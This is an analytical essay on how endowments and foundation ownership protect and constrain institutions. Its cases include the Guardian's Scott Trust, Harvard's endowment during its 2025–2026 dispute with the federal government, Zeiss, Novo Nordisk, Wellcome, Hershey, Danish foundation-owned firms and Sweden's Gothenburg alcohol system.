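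The fund was worth £1.35 billion in March 2026, and the newspaper business used £17 million more cash that year than it brought in (Ponsford, 2026, *Guardian grows revenue to record £282m boosted by US operation*). The table lists these figures alongside those from the Scott Trust's accounts for the two previous years. It counts the business's cash outflow as the payout, which slightly understates the total because the trust also funds a charity and other projects.

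| Year to March | Endowment at year end | Cash outflow | Payout rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | £1,274.9 million | £36.5 million | 2.9 per cent |
| 2025 | £1,246.3 million | £24.3 million | 1.9 per cent |
| 2026 | £1,350 million | £17 million | 1.3 per cent |

These rates are well below the usual 4 to 5 per cent, but the fund could not have supported much more. The Scott Trust Endowment's *Performance Report 2024/25* (2025) sets a target of inflation plus 5 per cent, which came to 8.2 per cent a year over the previous decade. The fund returned 6.3 per cent a year, or about 3 per cent after inflation. If the Guardian had spent 4.5 per cent a year, the fund would have lost value in real terms. At that rate, the fund would need about £6.6 billion to cover all the Guardian's costs of about £300 million a year.

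The Guardian once risked using up its endowment. Guardian Media Group's *Annual Report* (2025) reports that the company overspent by £85 million ten years earlier, when the fund was worth less than £800 million. At that rate, the money might have lasted about a decade. The company cut jobs and asked readers for voluntary contributions instead of putting its articles behind a paywall, and it broke even in 2019. An ordinary owner would probably have sold the paper or charged for access. The endowment gave the Guardian several years to try something else, but it could not have covered those losses indefinitely.

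Nearly two-thirds of the Guardian group's revenue comes from readers, and much of the rest comes from advertisers and licensing deals, including some with AI companies. The group's description of itself as "entirely free from political and commercial influence" is therefore an overstatement. No single reader, advertiser or licensee could close the paper by leaving, but an editor who angered a large share of the readers would soon need more money from the endowment.

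After a review in 2021, the trust also created a separate company to hold the investments, so that the newspaper's managers, who would like to spend the money, no longer run them (Scott Trust Endowment, 2024). The separation is only partial, because three of the company's seven directors also sit on the Scott Trust's board.

### The sale of the Observer

In 1993 Guardian Media Group bought the Observer, a Sunday newspaper founded in 1791. In September 2024 it disclosed that it was negotiating to sell the paper to Tortoise Media, a start-up led by James Harding, a former director of BBC News. Guardian and Observer journalists went on strike twice that December, for four days in total, in the first strikes at the Guardian in more than 50 years. The Scott Trust approved the sale in principle between the two strikes, and the sale was completed in April 2025.

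Both sides claimed to be defending the trust's values. The strikers said that the trust had taken responsibility for the Observer in 1993 and was now handing it to a company that had no endowment and needed outside investors. They thought the trust's fund of more than £1.2 billion existed to spare a liberal newspaper from needing such investors. The directors said that the two papers faced different problems and that Tortoise would bring new investment and build the Observer a proper digital presence. The Scott Trust describes promoting liberal journalism in general as a "secondary interest".

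The directors seem to have been right about the wording of the purpose, which names the Guardian and no other paper. The Observer had no claim of its own on the endowment during its 32 years under an endowed owner, and money spent on it would have left less for the Guardian. The directors did ask for some protection for the Observer. The trust invested in Tortoise, became one of its largest shareholders and took a seat on its board, and Tortoise promised to uphold the trust's journalistic standards in its editorial code. This is much weaker than the Guardian's protection, since the trust cannot control Tortoise with one board seat and other investors may later want to sell.

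### Harvard's $68 billion

Harvard's endowment was worth $68 billion on 30 June 2026, up from $56.9 billion a year earlier, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Stabilizes Finances With Strong Endowment Returns, Philanthropy* (2026). The university withdrew $2.6 billion from it over the year, which made up 39 per cent of operating revenue, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Harvard logs $100M surplus despite 20% drop in federal research money* (2026). The withdrawal was about 4.6 per cent of the endowment's opening value. Harvard would need an endowment of $147 billion to pay its whole budget of about $6.6 billion at a payout rate of 4.5 per cent.

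Harvard's endowment consists of roughly 15,000 separate funds. Donors have restricted 80 per cent of the money to particular uses, and Harvard has allocated most of the remainder to individual schools or units. Less than 5 per cent is free for use across the university. Ritu Kalra, Harvard's chief financial officer, told the Harvard Gazette, the university's own news service, that a fund given for cancer research cannot pay staff or maintain buildings in another school (*Our focus has been on resiliency*, 2026).

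The fully unrestricted part of Harvard's endowment is at most $3.4 billion, which yields about $153 million a year at a payout rate of 4.5 per cent. Harvard Magazine estimates that the university may have spent as much as $157 million in fiscal 2026 defending itself against the Trump administration. The legal bills alone could have used up all the endowment income that the university's leaders can spend as they like.

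### The dispute with the government

On 11 April 2025 the administration sent Harvard a list of demands that it presented as a response to antisemitism on campus. It wanted Harvard to change its governance, hiring and admissions, provide data for government audits, and have an outside party review its departments for "viewpoint diversity". It also wanted Harvard to end its diversity programmes and screen foreign applicants for hostility to American values. Harvard refused on 14 April. Within hours the government froze more than $2.2 billion in multi-year research grants, and in May it began to terminate them individually.

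Harvard sued, and in September 2025 Allison Burroughs, a federal district judge, ruled that the cuts were illegal retaliation for its refusal. She found that the research had little connection to discrimination against Jews (KSAT, *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts*, 2026). Her order restored more than $2.6 billion in funding, and payments began again.

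The government appealed, and three judges of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, heard the case on 5 October 2026. The government's lawyer, Michael Velchik, argued mainly that the dispute concerned broken contracts and so belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. "There's no First Amendment right to money," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026).

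The claims court can award compensation, but it generally cannot hear a free-speech claim or order an agency to resume a grant. If the government's argument succeeded, Harvard would have to base its case on the terms of its contracts and might wait years to be paid. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in two emergency orders in 2025 about other cancelled grants, so the government's position is stronger than Harvard's victory in the lower court suggests.

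Harvard's lawyer, Paul Clement, replied that the university's constitutional claims did not depend on any contract. Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) reports that he also called it inconsistent for the government to accept the district court's authority over the original freeze but contest it over the terminations, since both raised the same free-speech questions. The conservative Free Beacon's *Harvard Has No Entitlement to Federal Billions, Federal Lawyer Tells Appeals Court* reports that he asked the judges to imagine a future administration cutting off Catholic University for holding too many Masses. Judge Sandra Lynch observed that the government had not investigated or made findings before it acted. The judges did not rule that day.

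Harvard and the administration have discussed a settlement but have not agreed on one that would end this case. Higher Ed Dive (2025) reported that the administration sought $500 million in 2025 and that Harvard's president, Alan Garber, dismissed the idea. The government has also pursued Harvard over its admissions records, at one point threatening its access to federal student aid.

### The endowment tax

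Congress can take money from the endowment itself by taxing its income. Since 2017 it had taxed the net investment income of the wealthiest private universities at 1.4 per cent, close to the rate for private foundations. A tax and spending law of July 2025 raised the rate to as much as 8 per cent. The top rate applies to universities with more than $2 million of endowment per student. Harvard had about $2.3 million for each of its 24,519 degree students in 2025.

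Harvard began paying the higher tax rate in the fiscal year that started on 1 July 2026 and expects it to cost about $300 million a year. To help pay the tax, it has held its endowment distribution flat for that year, despite a 27.1 per cent investment return the year before. At a payout rate of 4.5 per cent, $6.7 billion of endowment would produce $300 million a year, so the tax affects Harvard's annual budget roughly as much as losing a tenth of the fund would.

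Harvard's endowment helped the university resist the executive branch, but it also gave Congress something to tax. Harvard would find the tax much harder to challenge on free-speech grounds than the grant cuts, because the tax is an ordinary statute that applies to every university above its thresholds.

### Why Harvard could sue but could not become independent

The value of Harvard's endowment is clearest in comparison with Columbia, which settled with the government. Columbia lost about $400 million in federal grants and contracts in March 2025 and agreed that July to pay $221 million. It had an endowment of about $15 billion and received around $1.3 billion a year in federal research money. Harvard had more than three times the endowment and about half the federal research income. The government's demands also differed, and Harvard's leaders might have fought even with a smaller endowment.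 But both they and the government knew that Harvard could pay lawyers and researchers for a long time.

Harvard still needed cash quickly. Its *Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) records $250 million of emergency support for research and $1.2 billion of new long-term debt. Its endowment exceeds $50 billion, but much of it is in private equity and hedge funds, which are slow to sell.

In fiscal 2026 Harvard paid $400 million of the $1.2 billion cost of its research. Its federal research revenue fell 19.5 per cent to $506 million, even though that total included $116 million for grants that the government had terminated and then restored. Harvard's finance chiefs attributed the decline to fewer new awards and slower spending on existing ones. A court can reinstate a cancelled grant, but it has much less control over whether an agency awards Harvard a new one. The endowment can replace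 some of the lost federal money, but it cannot give researchers access to federal programmes, data or facilities.

Donor restrictions made the adjustment harder. Harvard ended fiscal 2026 with a $100 million surplus overall, but the flexible funds that pay for general operations ran a deficit of nearly $80 million despite a hiring freeze and job cuts. The Faculty of Arts and Sciences draws 54 per cent of its budget from the endowment, more than the university as a whole. It still had a deficit in its unrestricted funds, took $38 million from reserves and laid off 165 people, according to Harvard Magazine's *FAS Reports Financial Stability, But Rising Debt* (2026).

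Harvard's explanation that its endowment is not a bank account is true but incomplete. Raising the payout by one percentage point for a year would have produced about $570 million, nearly as much as Harvard's federal research revenue in fiscal 2025. Most of that money would have come with donors' conditions, but a fund for cancer research can replace a frozen cancer research grant. Harvard also chose to protect the endowment's future value, partly because it is legally obliged to and partly because nobody knew how long the dispute would last. Spending an extra $570 million every year would be much harder to justify.

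More than a quarter of Harvard's students come from abroad, and only the government can admit them to the country. Harvard could have afforded to lose their tuition, but its money could not get them visas. In May 2025 the Department of Homeland Security revoked the certification that lets Harvard enrol foreign students, and in June President Trump issued a proclamation barring their entry. Burroughs blocked both measures. The proclamation expired after six months, but the First Circuit was still considering what to do about her injunction in October 2026, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Questions Need To Rule On Expired Harvard Visa Ban*.

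Trump also threatened to revoke Harvard's tax-exempt status. Losing that status could make far more of Harvard's income taxable, end tax deductions for its donors and raise its borrowing costs. Federal law forbids a president to ask the tax agency to audit a particular taxpayer, so a revocation on his orders would face a serious legal challenge. Harvard could still borrow as a tax-exempt institution in spring 2026, when a state agency issued $696 million of bonds for it (MassDevelopment's *Revenue Bonds, Harvard University Issue, Series 2026A* (2026)). A larger endowment makes the threat of revocation worse, because there is more investment income to tax.

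### Whether endowments make institutions unaccountable

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith complained that most Oxford professors had given up even the pretence of teaching. He blamed endowments, which paid them whether or not their students learned anything, while a teacher who lived on fees had to satisfy the people paying. Modern critics similarly argue that an institution that doesn't have to persuade anyone to pay can become complacent, and that a board that chooses its own successors may not notice. They add that Harvard's tax exemption makes the public a contributor with no say over the money.

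Some evidence suggests that universities care too much about the size of their funds. Brown, Dimmock and colleagues (2014) found in *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* that American universities tended to cut payouts below what their own rules implied after investment losses, which is often when a university most needs the money. A board that hoards this way protects the endowment at the expense of the work it is supposed to fund.

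Defenders can reply that the Guardian and Harvard have much more to lose than Smith's professors did, because neither relies on its endowment alone. The Guardian earns well over 90 per cent of what it spends, and its readers can stop contributing at any time. Harvard competes for students, staff, grants and new gifts, and its donors gave a record $684 million for immediate use in fiscal 2026.

A university can also be accountable to the public without officials being able to withdraw its money whenever they disapprove. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 already lets the government cut off funds to a university that tolerates discrimination, after notice, a hearing and a finding. Harvard's endowment doesn't exempt it from that process, and Lynch complained that the administration had not followed it. This seems a good answer to the claim that Harvard needs a more dependent budget to obey the law.

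It works less well for decisions that break no law but may betray an institution's purpose. Harvard's trustees must at least respect the conditions attached to thousands of gifts, and the Massachusetts attorney general can enforce those conditions. The Scott Trust's directors had no comparable supervisor when they sold the Observer, and the staff who disagreed with them could do little except go on strike.

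## Companies owned by foundations: Zeiss, Novo Nordisk and Wellcome

The Scott Trust sold Auto Trader so that the Guardian would not depend on a single business, but most foundations that own companies keep one company indefinitely. This arrangement is particularly common in Denmark. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) report in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* that foundations there controlled a quarter of the 100 largest companies and 70 per cent of the stock market's value.

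Foundation ownership protects a company well against outside shareholders, but it did not protect the German optics maker Zeiss against governments, or the directors of the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk against their own foundation. The British drug company Wellcome lost its independence because the trust that had once owned all of it agreed to sell its shares.

### How the control works

The founder usually creates the foundation late in life and gives it a controlling stake in the company. In Denmark this gift must be irrevocable. The founder also writes a charter, which sets the foundation's purposes and often requires it to keep a majority of the company. The charter of the Hempel Foundation, which owns a Danish paint maker, is typical. It requires the foundation to secure the continuation and development of the Hempel companies before giving to charity.

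The founder picks the first board, which usually appoints its own new members after that. Carlsberg is an exception, because the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints its foundation's whole board. Foundation directors receive a fixed fee and no stock options, so they gain little personally if the company's profits rise. In Hansmann and Thomsen's sample, the fee was on average a little more than $13,000 a year.

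The foundation votes its shares at the company's annual meeting and elects the company's directors, except any elected by employees. The directors hire and dismiss the chief executive. Large foundations often hold their shares through a holding company, which votes them and manages the foundation's other investments, so the foundation's own staff can concentrate on grants.

The Danish state supervises these foundations lightly. The regulator checks that a foundation obeys its charter and the law, but cannot intervene in business decisions. It can replace directors only for gross violations, which do not include running the company badly. Hansmann and Thomsen knew of only one recent case, involving a foundation created to evade creditors. Private parties generally cannot sue over mismanagement either, so a Danish foundation's directors are nearly as free from outside correction as the Scott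 Trust's.

### Zeiss

The physicist Ernst Abbe became a partner in Carl Zeiss's optical workshop in Jena in 1875. After Zeiss died in 1888, Abbe looked for a way to keep the firm together. According to *Zeiss Company History* (2019), published by the British opticians' association ABDO, he had in mind the Munich optical institute once run by Joseph von Fraunhofer, which collapsed when Fraunhofer's estate was divided among his heirs. Abbe first wanted to give his shares to the University of Jena, but that plan failed for legal reasons, according to the Carl Zeiss Foundation. He created the foundation in 1889 and transferred his shares in the workshop and a related glassworks, Schott, to it in 1891.

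Abbe's statute of 1896 protected the employees as well as the firm. It regulated their hours, pay, leave and pensions, and set up an independent workers' committee to advise the managers. It limited the highest salary to ten times the average worker's earnings and forbade discrimination based on descent, religion or politics. Abbe also used the profits to support the university.

But Abbe's statute gave the foundation's administration to the government department responsible for the University of Jena, rather than to a self-perpetuating board. This probably seemed safe under the grand dukes of Saxe-Weimar, but it meant that anyone who took over the government also took over the foundation. In August 1932 the Nazi party came to lead the state of Thuringia, which included Jena. National racial laws then overrode the statute's ban on discrimination, and a law of 1934 abolished elected workers'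 councils throughout German industry. During the war Zeiss made optics for the military and used forced labour. Abbe had designed the foundation to stop heirs from breaking up the company, and it gave Zeiss no practical way to refuse a dictatorship that was also a major customer.

American troops occupied Jena in April 1945. When they handed the city to the Soviet army that summer, they took dozens of Zeiss managers and scientists west, and this group started a new Zeiss business in Oberkochen. In June 1948 the authorities in the Soviet zone expropriated the Jena factories without compensation. The foundation then got a new legal seat in Heidenheim, West Germany, but East German officials maintained that the real foundation was still in Jena. The two sides fought over the Zeiss name in courts in several countries until they reached an agreement in 1971. They reunited in the early 1990s.

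The foundation still owns Zeiss and Schott, which became stock corporations in a 2004 reform. According to ZEISS, the foundation's statutes forbid it to sell its shares in either company. This is strong protection against a takeover. But the foundation survived in 1948 mainly because skilled people had left Jena and a friendlier state was willing to recognise it.

### Novo Nordisk

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns a holding company, Novo Holdings, which has about 28 per cent of Novo Nordisk's capital and 77 per cent of its votes. The difference comes from two classes of stock. Novo Holdings owns all the A shares, which carry ten times as many votes as B shares of the same face value. If A shares make up a fraction a of the capital and each carries k times the votes of a B share, their share of the votes is:

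V = ka / (ka + 1 − a)

A shares carry ten times as many votes as B shares and make up about 24 per cent of Novo Nordisk's capital, so they hold 2.4 / (2.4 + 0.76), or 76 per cent, of the votes. The holding company's B shares provide the rest of the foundation's votes. A shares would still hold a majority of the votes if they made up just over 9 per cent of the capital, so the company can issue a lot of B shares to raise money before the foundation loses control.

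The foundation used its votes in 2025. Novo Nordisk, which makes the diabetes and weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, had fallen behind its American rival Eli Lilly, its share price had slumped, and it replaced its chief executive that year. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who ran the company from 2000 to 2016 and had chaired the foundation since 2018, joined the company's board in May, at first as an observer. Fortune (2025) reported that he was expected to become a full director in 2026.

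On 21 October the company's chairman, Helge Lund, announced that he would leave with six other directors. Lund said in a company statement (Novo Nordisk, 2025) that the board had proposed adding some new skills "while also maintaining continuity", whereas the foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration". The foundation wanted to speed up structural change and restore the company's momentum, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Novo Nordisk Board Shakeup After Governance Dispute with Foundation*. It was also dissatisfied with how the company had handled the American market. Of the twelve directors, only Kasim Kutay, the chief executive of Novo Holdings, and four directors elected by employees stayed.

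On 14 November, shareholders elected Sørensen as chairman, along with other candidates the foundation had proposed. One of its original candidates, Mikael Dolsten, did not stand. The foundation left it to the new board to find two more directors for the annual meeting in March 2026. Sørensen gave up the chair of Novo Holdings, but one of the new directors, Britt Meelby Jensen, was due to become its vice chair, according to Novo Holdings (2025), so the owner and the company remained closely connected.

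The other shareholders owned about 72 per cent of the capital but could not have stopped any of this, even by voting together. The directors who left had no protection from the foundation. Its complaints, about a fallen share price and a faster competitor, were much like those an impatient investor might have made. Foundation control spared Novo Nordisk a hostile takeover but did not make its owner tolerant of slow decisions. A foundation that cared more about caution could have used the same votes to slow the company down.

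### Wellcome and the duty to diversify

Sir Henry Wellcome died in 1936 and left his drug company to a charitable trust. For the next half-century the trust owned all of the company and had no other assets. His will resembled a Danish charter in most respects but had a different purpose. The trust existed to fund research into medicine and its history with the company's profits, not to preserve the company.

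Trustees' duty of prudence ordinarily requires them to diversify, because spreading money across many investments lowers risk without necessarily lowering the expected return. Suppose that the yearly return on any one company's shares has a standard deviation σ, a common measure of how widely returns vary, and that any two companies' returns have a correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they move together exactly. A fund divided equally among n such companies has a standard deviation of:

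σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

If σ is 30 per cent and ρ is 0.3, the standard deviation is 30 per cent for a fund with one company and about 17 per cent for a fund with 50. If all the companies have the same expected return, the two funds do too. A trustee who keeps everything in one company is therefore taking much more risk with the beneficiaries' money and should expect no extra return. A founder can set aside the duty to diversify by instructing the trustees to keep the company, as Abbe did. Without such an instruction, trustees need a reason to keep it that is connected to the trust's purpose.

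Wellcome's trustees decided in December 1983 that the trust would be more secure with other sources of income. In February 1986 they floated the company in London and raised about £200 million by selling slightly more than a quarter of the trust's shares, according to Wellcome Collection, which keeps the trust's archives. The Independent gives the proportion as 21 per cent and adds that the flotation was also meant to let the company pay for acquisitions with listed shares. The trust's remaining stake was worth about £600 million at the 1986 price, so roughly three-quarters of its money was still in one company. The trustees later asked a court for a general power to sell more shares, and a second sale in 1992 reduced the trust's holding to about 40 per cent.

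In January 1995 Glaxo, a larger British drug company, offered about £9 billion for Wellcome. The trust no longer had a majority, and it had already agreed to accept the offer for its 39.5 per cent, subject to the High Court's approval. The Pharma Letter reported that Wellcome's shares rose 40 per cent on the news, from 688 to 963 pence. Wellcome's directors opposed the offer (Bagley and Khanna, 1995, *The Sale of Wellcome plc (B)*) and told shareholders that the company was worth more. Glaxo completed the takeover that year.

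The duty to diversify explains the sales of 1986 and 1992 better than the sale to Glaxo. The trustees could have sold the rest of their shares gradually to many investors, and Wellcome might have stayed independent for some time. But they would have had to justify refusing a large premium. Times Higher Education's *Wellcome's sale boosts balances* (1995) estimated that the sale could add £60 million a year to the trust's funding for medical research. The trust expected to spend £156 million that year. The trustees would have struggled to argue that keeping one drug company independent did more for medicine than the extra research.

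The same conflict can arise in any charity with most of its wealth in one company, including the OpenAI Foundation. If the charity's stated purpose does not require it to keep control of the company, the trustees' legal duties put them under pressure to accept a high enough offer.

### Hershey

In Pennsylvania, a similar attempt to diversify failed. The chocolate maker Milton Hershey had left control of his company to a trust that funds a boarding school for children from low-income families. In 2002 the trust owned 31 per cent of the common stock but had 77 per cent of the votes, according to the Southeast Missourian. It had kept control despite the American limit on foundations' business holdings. More than half of its $5.4 billion endowment was in Hershey stock, and on 25 July it announced it was exploring a sale to meet its duty to diversify.

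School alumni and people in the town of Hershey protested. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, sued to stop the sale. He argued that the loss of jobs and tax revenue could devastate the area, where about 6,200 people worked for the company. In early September a judge, Warren Morgan, issued a temporary injunction so that the court could consider the harm to the community. The trust appealed, arguing that the order prevented the trustees from carrying out their obligations. Later that month it turned down a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley and called off the sale. It also promised to ask for court approval before any future sale, according to Just Food. Pennsylvania then changed its law to require trustees in this position to consider the effect of a sale on the community.

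As attorney general, Fisher was responsible for enforcing the trust's purpose, which was to support the school. The town was not a beneficiary, so he was using his power for people whom the trustees had no duty to put first, and putting the school's endowment at risk. His defenders can reply that Milton Hershey built both the town and the school and would not have wanted to ruin either. This is a reasonable guess about his wishes, but according to Fortune (2016), the trust's deed requires the trust to support the school.

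It is unclear what the failed sale cost the school. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2008) calculated that Hershey's investors had earned almost nothing over five years, while Nestlé's earned 19 per cent a year. Robert Sitkoff and Jonathan Klick, two law professors, studied how Hershey's share price moved around the proposed sale and concluded that the trust's control was inefficient. Hansmann and Thomsen object that the study covers one incident at one company. They note that Hershey beat its industry and the wider market over the four years around the incident, and had done so over at least 35 years. Relying on one stock is still risky, even with a long record of good returns. In 2016 Hershey still made up more than two-thirds of the trust's investments, and Sitkoff told Fortune (2016) that the trust could diversify away this risk "without compromising expected return".

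### How Danish foundation-owned companies perform

Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School studied the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that the foundation-owned ones performed slightly better than the others (*Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, 1996). Economists would normally expect foundation-owned companies to do badly, because nobody outside can remove the people in charge and those people do not share in the profits.

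*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) is a larger study that looks at borrowing and survival instead of profit. It compares 394 foundation-owned companies with about 50,000 other Danish companies from 2003 to 2012, leaving out financial firms. The foundation-owned companies were much larger on average, so the study also compares them separately with large companies and with family-owned ones.

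| Measure | Foundation-owned | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 817 | 38 |
| Equity as a share of assets | 52 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Index of long-term behaviour (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Estimated chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Companies alive at 30 that were gone by 60 | 30 per cent | 80 per cent |

Equity is the part of a company's assets that its owners have financed, so a higher share means less debt. After adjusting for size, profitability, industry and year, Thomsen and colleagues still found that the equity share was 11 percentage points higher in foundation-owned companies than in all the others. The difference was 8 points compared with large companies and 6 compared with family companies. Hansmann and Thomsen also report that foundation-owned companies' earnings vary less from year to year. Both results suggest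 that these companies take less financial risk. This may be partly because they cannot easily issue new shares without diluting the foundation's votes, so they have to keep larger reserves.

There is much less evidence that foundation-owned companies invest more for the long term. The difference in the index is very small, and they scored lower than other large companies on its investment component. That result is not conclusive because the data on research spending were poor. Their managers left less often, after the study adjusted for the number of managers at each company. But when a company lost money, its managers were more likely to leave if a foundation owned it than if a family did. This is closer to what happened at Novo Nordisk than to the usual picture of a patient owner.

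The survival figures are much weaker evidence for foundation ownership than they first appear. A founder often sets up a foundation about 30 years after starting the company, so companies that failed early never had the chance to become foundation-owned. The last row of the table mostly corrects for this by starting at age 30. But the study also counted a company as gone if it disappeared in a merger, so some of the companies that "died" may have been healthy ones whose owners accepted a good offer. A foundation that refuses to sell keeps its company alive on this measure even if a buyer would have run it better. The difference in the rate of disappearance between foundation-owned and family companies was also not statistically significant.

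Hansmann and Thomsen conclude from earlier studies that Danish foundation-owned companies are about as profitable as others, with three qualifications. Foreign buyers often acquire the most profitable ordinary companies, which then drop out of the comparison. Companies short of capital may take up only their best projects, which raises their average return but not necessarily their total profit. And small foundation-owned companies tend to do worse than their competitors, while large ones do better. These studies also measure success for the owner, so a brewery or a drug company could do well by all these measures and still sell harmful products.

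### Distance between the foundation and the managers

Hansmann and Thomsen then asked why some foundation-owned companies do better than others. They studied 110 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008, in each of which a foundation held more than half the votes. They gave each one a point for each of these features:

- No more than two members of the foundation's board sit on the company's board.
- Private outside investors own some of the company's shares.
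- The company's outside shares trade on the stock exchange.
- The foundation owns more than one company.
- The foundation and the company have different addresses.
- The foundation's charter has a general charitable purpose.

The second and third features exclude each other, so the highest possible score is 5. Hansmann and Thomsen's *Managerial Distance and Virtual Owners*, an earlier version of the work, called this quality managerial distance. They proposed that a foundation's directors judge a company more as an owner would if they do not also help to run it. If the same people sit on both boards, they have to supervise themselves. Such overlap was common, and it was complete at 39 per cent of the companies.

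Each additional point was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher, compared with an average return of 5 per cent. Companies with separate boards earned 6.4 per cent and the rest earned 3.8 per cent. Returns were highest, however, where the boards overlapped slightly, with company directors holding up to a quarter of the foundation board's seats (one or two on a typical board of six). A foundation probably needs someone who knows what is happening inside the company.

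It is uncertain which causes which, since a profitable company can more easily list its shares or pay for a separate office. Hansmann and Thomsen checked this using 1998 scores for the 84 companies where they could calculate them. These scores predicted profits in 2003 to 2008, while profits in 1998 did not predict later profits, and companies with higher profits in 1998 tended to have lower scores later. This is fairly good evidence that distance came first, but it does not rule out a third factor, such as a capable founder who built a strong company and designed its foundation well. Few companies changed their arrangements during the study, and when Hansmann and Thomsen compared each company only with itself over time, the effect largely disappeared.

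### What selection leaves open

Founders decide which companies go to foundations, and they are unlikely to choose failing ones, so these companies may have been stronger from the start. Hansmann and Thomsen doubt that this explains the results, because the companies in their sample had been owned by foundations for about four decades on average, long enough for an early advantage to fade. Thomsen and colleagues, however, think it very likely that founders choose foundations for companies already suited to foundation ownership, especially ones that can pay for their own growth, and they advise against forcing it on others.

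Danish savings banks offer a rough test of what happens when nobody makes that choice for a particular company. A 1988 law let these cooperatives become stock companies controlled by foundations. They had no celebrated founder and a mediocre record. Of the 17 that converted, only six survived to 2009, and some of the failures followed excessive risk-taking before the financial crisis. The law had also required most of each foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board, a rule that the Danish legislature dropped in 2011. The banks may have failed because they were already weak, because their foundations were too close to the managers, or because banking is riskier than industries such as brewing. Seventeen cases are too few to separate these explanations.

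## Selling a harmful product without private owners: Swedish alcohol companies and Purdue Pharma's successor

Most founders who give a company to a foundation want to preserve the business or spend its profits on a cause. In the two cases here, public authorities changed a seller's ownership to reduce the harm its product did. In the nineteenth century, many Swedish towns gave their trade in spirits to companies whose shareholders could earn only a small fixed return. As part of its bankruptcy, Purdue Pharma, the American maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, handed its business in May 2026 to a company owned by a nonprofit foundation. Both arrangements give public bodies some of the profits, and therefore a reason to want sales to continue.

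### The Gothenburg system

In the early nineteenth century, Swedes drank as much as 34 litres of spirits per person each year, mostly brännvin, distilled from grain or potatoes. Sweden banned home distilling in 1855 and tightened the licensing of retail sales. Unless a town made other arrangements, each licence went to the highest bidder whom the provincial governor considered "fit and proper", according to *Sweden. Its People and its Industry*, a government handbook from the early 1900s. The auctions tended to favour the most energetic sellers, because whoever expected to sell the most spirits could bid the most.

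The alternative started in the mining town of Falun in 1850, and Gothenburg developed it more fully from 1865, according to Blomquist and von Koch's *The Temperance Movement*. A town gave its spirits licences to a single company, whose shareholders were local citizens with a little capital at stake. The managers of the company's public houses received a salary and could keep the profit on food, but they handed over all the money from spirits, so they gained nothing by encouraging customers to drink more of them. The shareholders received a capped return, and the rest of the profit went to the public.

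The cap was 6 per cent under Gothenburg's original grant, according to an older report reproduced in *The Gothenburg licensing system part one* (2018). The official handbook of 1914, *Sweden*, gives 5 per cent as the general rule. If a company has capital K, a cap c and a yearly profit P that exceeds the cap, the profit divides as follows:

Shareholders receive cK, and the public receives P − cK

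The Gothenburg company had called up £5,700 of capital, so a 6 per cent return came to £342 a year. The surplus above that averaged about £30,000, so shareholders received slightly more than 1 per cent of the profit. They would have received the same £342 if the company had lost half its trade. Anyone buying shares also needed the directors' permission, which presumably helped to keep out distillers, who would have gained from higher sales despite the 6 per cent cap.

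Other rules applied to every seller. Nobody could sell spirits to minors or drunk customers, and a publican who sold spirits on credit could not recover the debt in court. On Sundays publicans could serve spirits only with meals.

### What happened to drinking

By the early 1900s, 87 of Sweden's 92 towns had adopted the system. *Sweden. Its People and its Industry* reports that retail and public-house licences for spirits in Swedish towns fell from 216 per 100,000 inhabitants in 1870 to 80 in 1900. Over roughly the last twenty years of that period, spirits consumption per head fell by about 40 per cent in Stockholm and 45 per cent in Gothenburg. The handbook concludes that the system's good effects "cannot well be disputed".

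These results can be disputed to some extent. In the same decades, a large temperance movement was persuading Swedes to stop drinking, and the state was taxing spirits heavily. The companies also lacked a full monopoly. About 75 people, mostly in the countryside, held older, privileged licences and controlled some 40 per cent of the national trade in spirits. The towns' figures may not include what townspeople bought from them. In Gothenburg, about 600 places still sold beer independently of the company in the early 1900s, so some drinkers probably switched from spirits to beer rather than drinking less.

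The fall in licences is better evidence, because the companies directly controlled how many they used. A private publican who closed his bar lost his living, whereas a company that left a licence unused lost some surplus, and its shareholders were no worse off as long as they still received their 5 or 6 per cent.

### The towns' interest in the profits

The main criticism of the system concerned the surplus. Under the original grant, Gothenburg was to spend it on improving the lives of the working classes. In 1868, three years after the company started, the town authorities insisted on using it to reduce local taxes instead. At the time, a person's votes in Swedish town elections increased with the tax they paid, so the people who saved most from lower taxes also had the most influence over the council.

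The town's financial interest was sometimes compatible with temperance. If the company raised its prices by 10 per cent and sold 5 per cent less, its takings would rise by 4.5 per cent (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045), and its costs would fall because it would buy less spirit. A town that wanted revenue could therefore support high prices. But the town lost money when the company closed public houses, shortened opening hours or turned away heavy drinkers, because these measures reduced sales without raising the price. Heavy drinkers were the customers most at risk and among the most profitable.

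The state tried to spread the money more widely. By 1900 a town kept part of the sales fees and company profits. The rest, together with the fees from country districts, went to county councils, agricultural societies and rural communities, mostly in proportion to population, according to *Sweden. Its People and its Industry*. This made each recipient less dependent on its own drinkers but gave many more bodies an interest in the total revenue. A town could also keep a larger share if it adopted the company system. The handbook cites this as one reason so many towns did, so the 87 adoptions are weak evidence that the system reduced harm.

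Norway, which introduced similar companies under an 1871 law, saw the danger earlier. Its companies at first gave their surplus to charities and public amenities that local taxes did not already pay for, such as parks, libraries and temperance societies. A town council could not use the money to cut taxes, so it had less reason to encourage sales. But the charities came to rely on the money, and towns still welcomed amenities that they would otherwise have had to fund.

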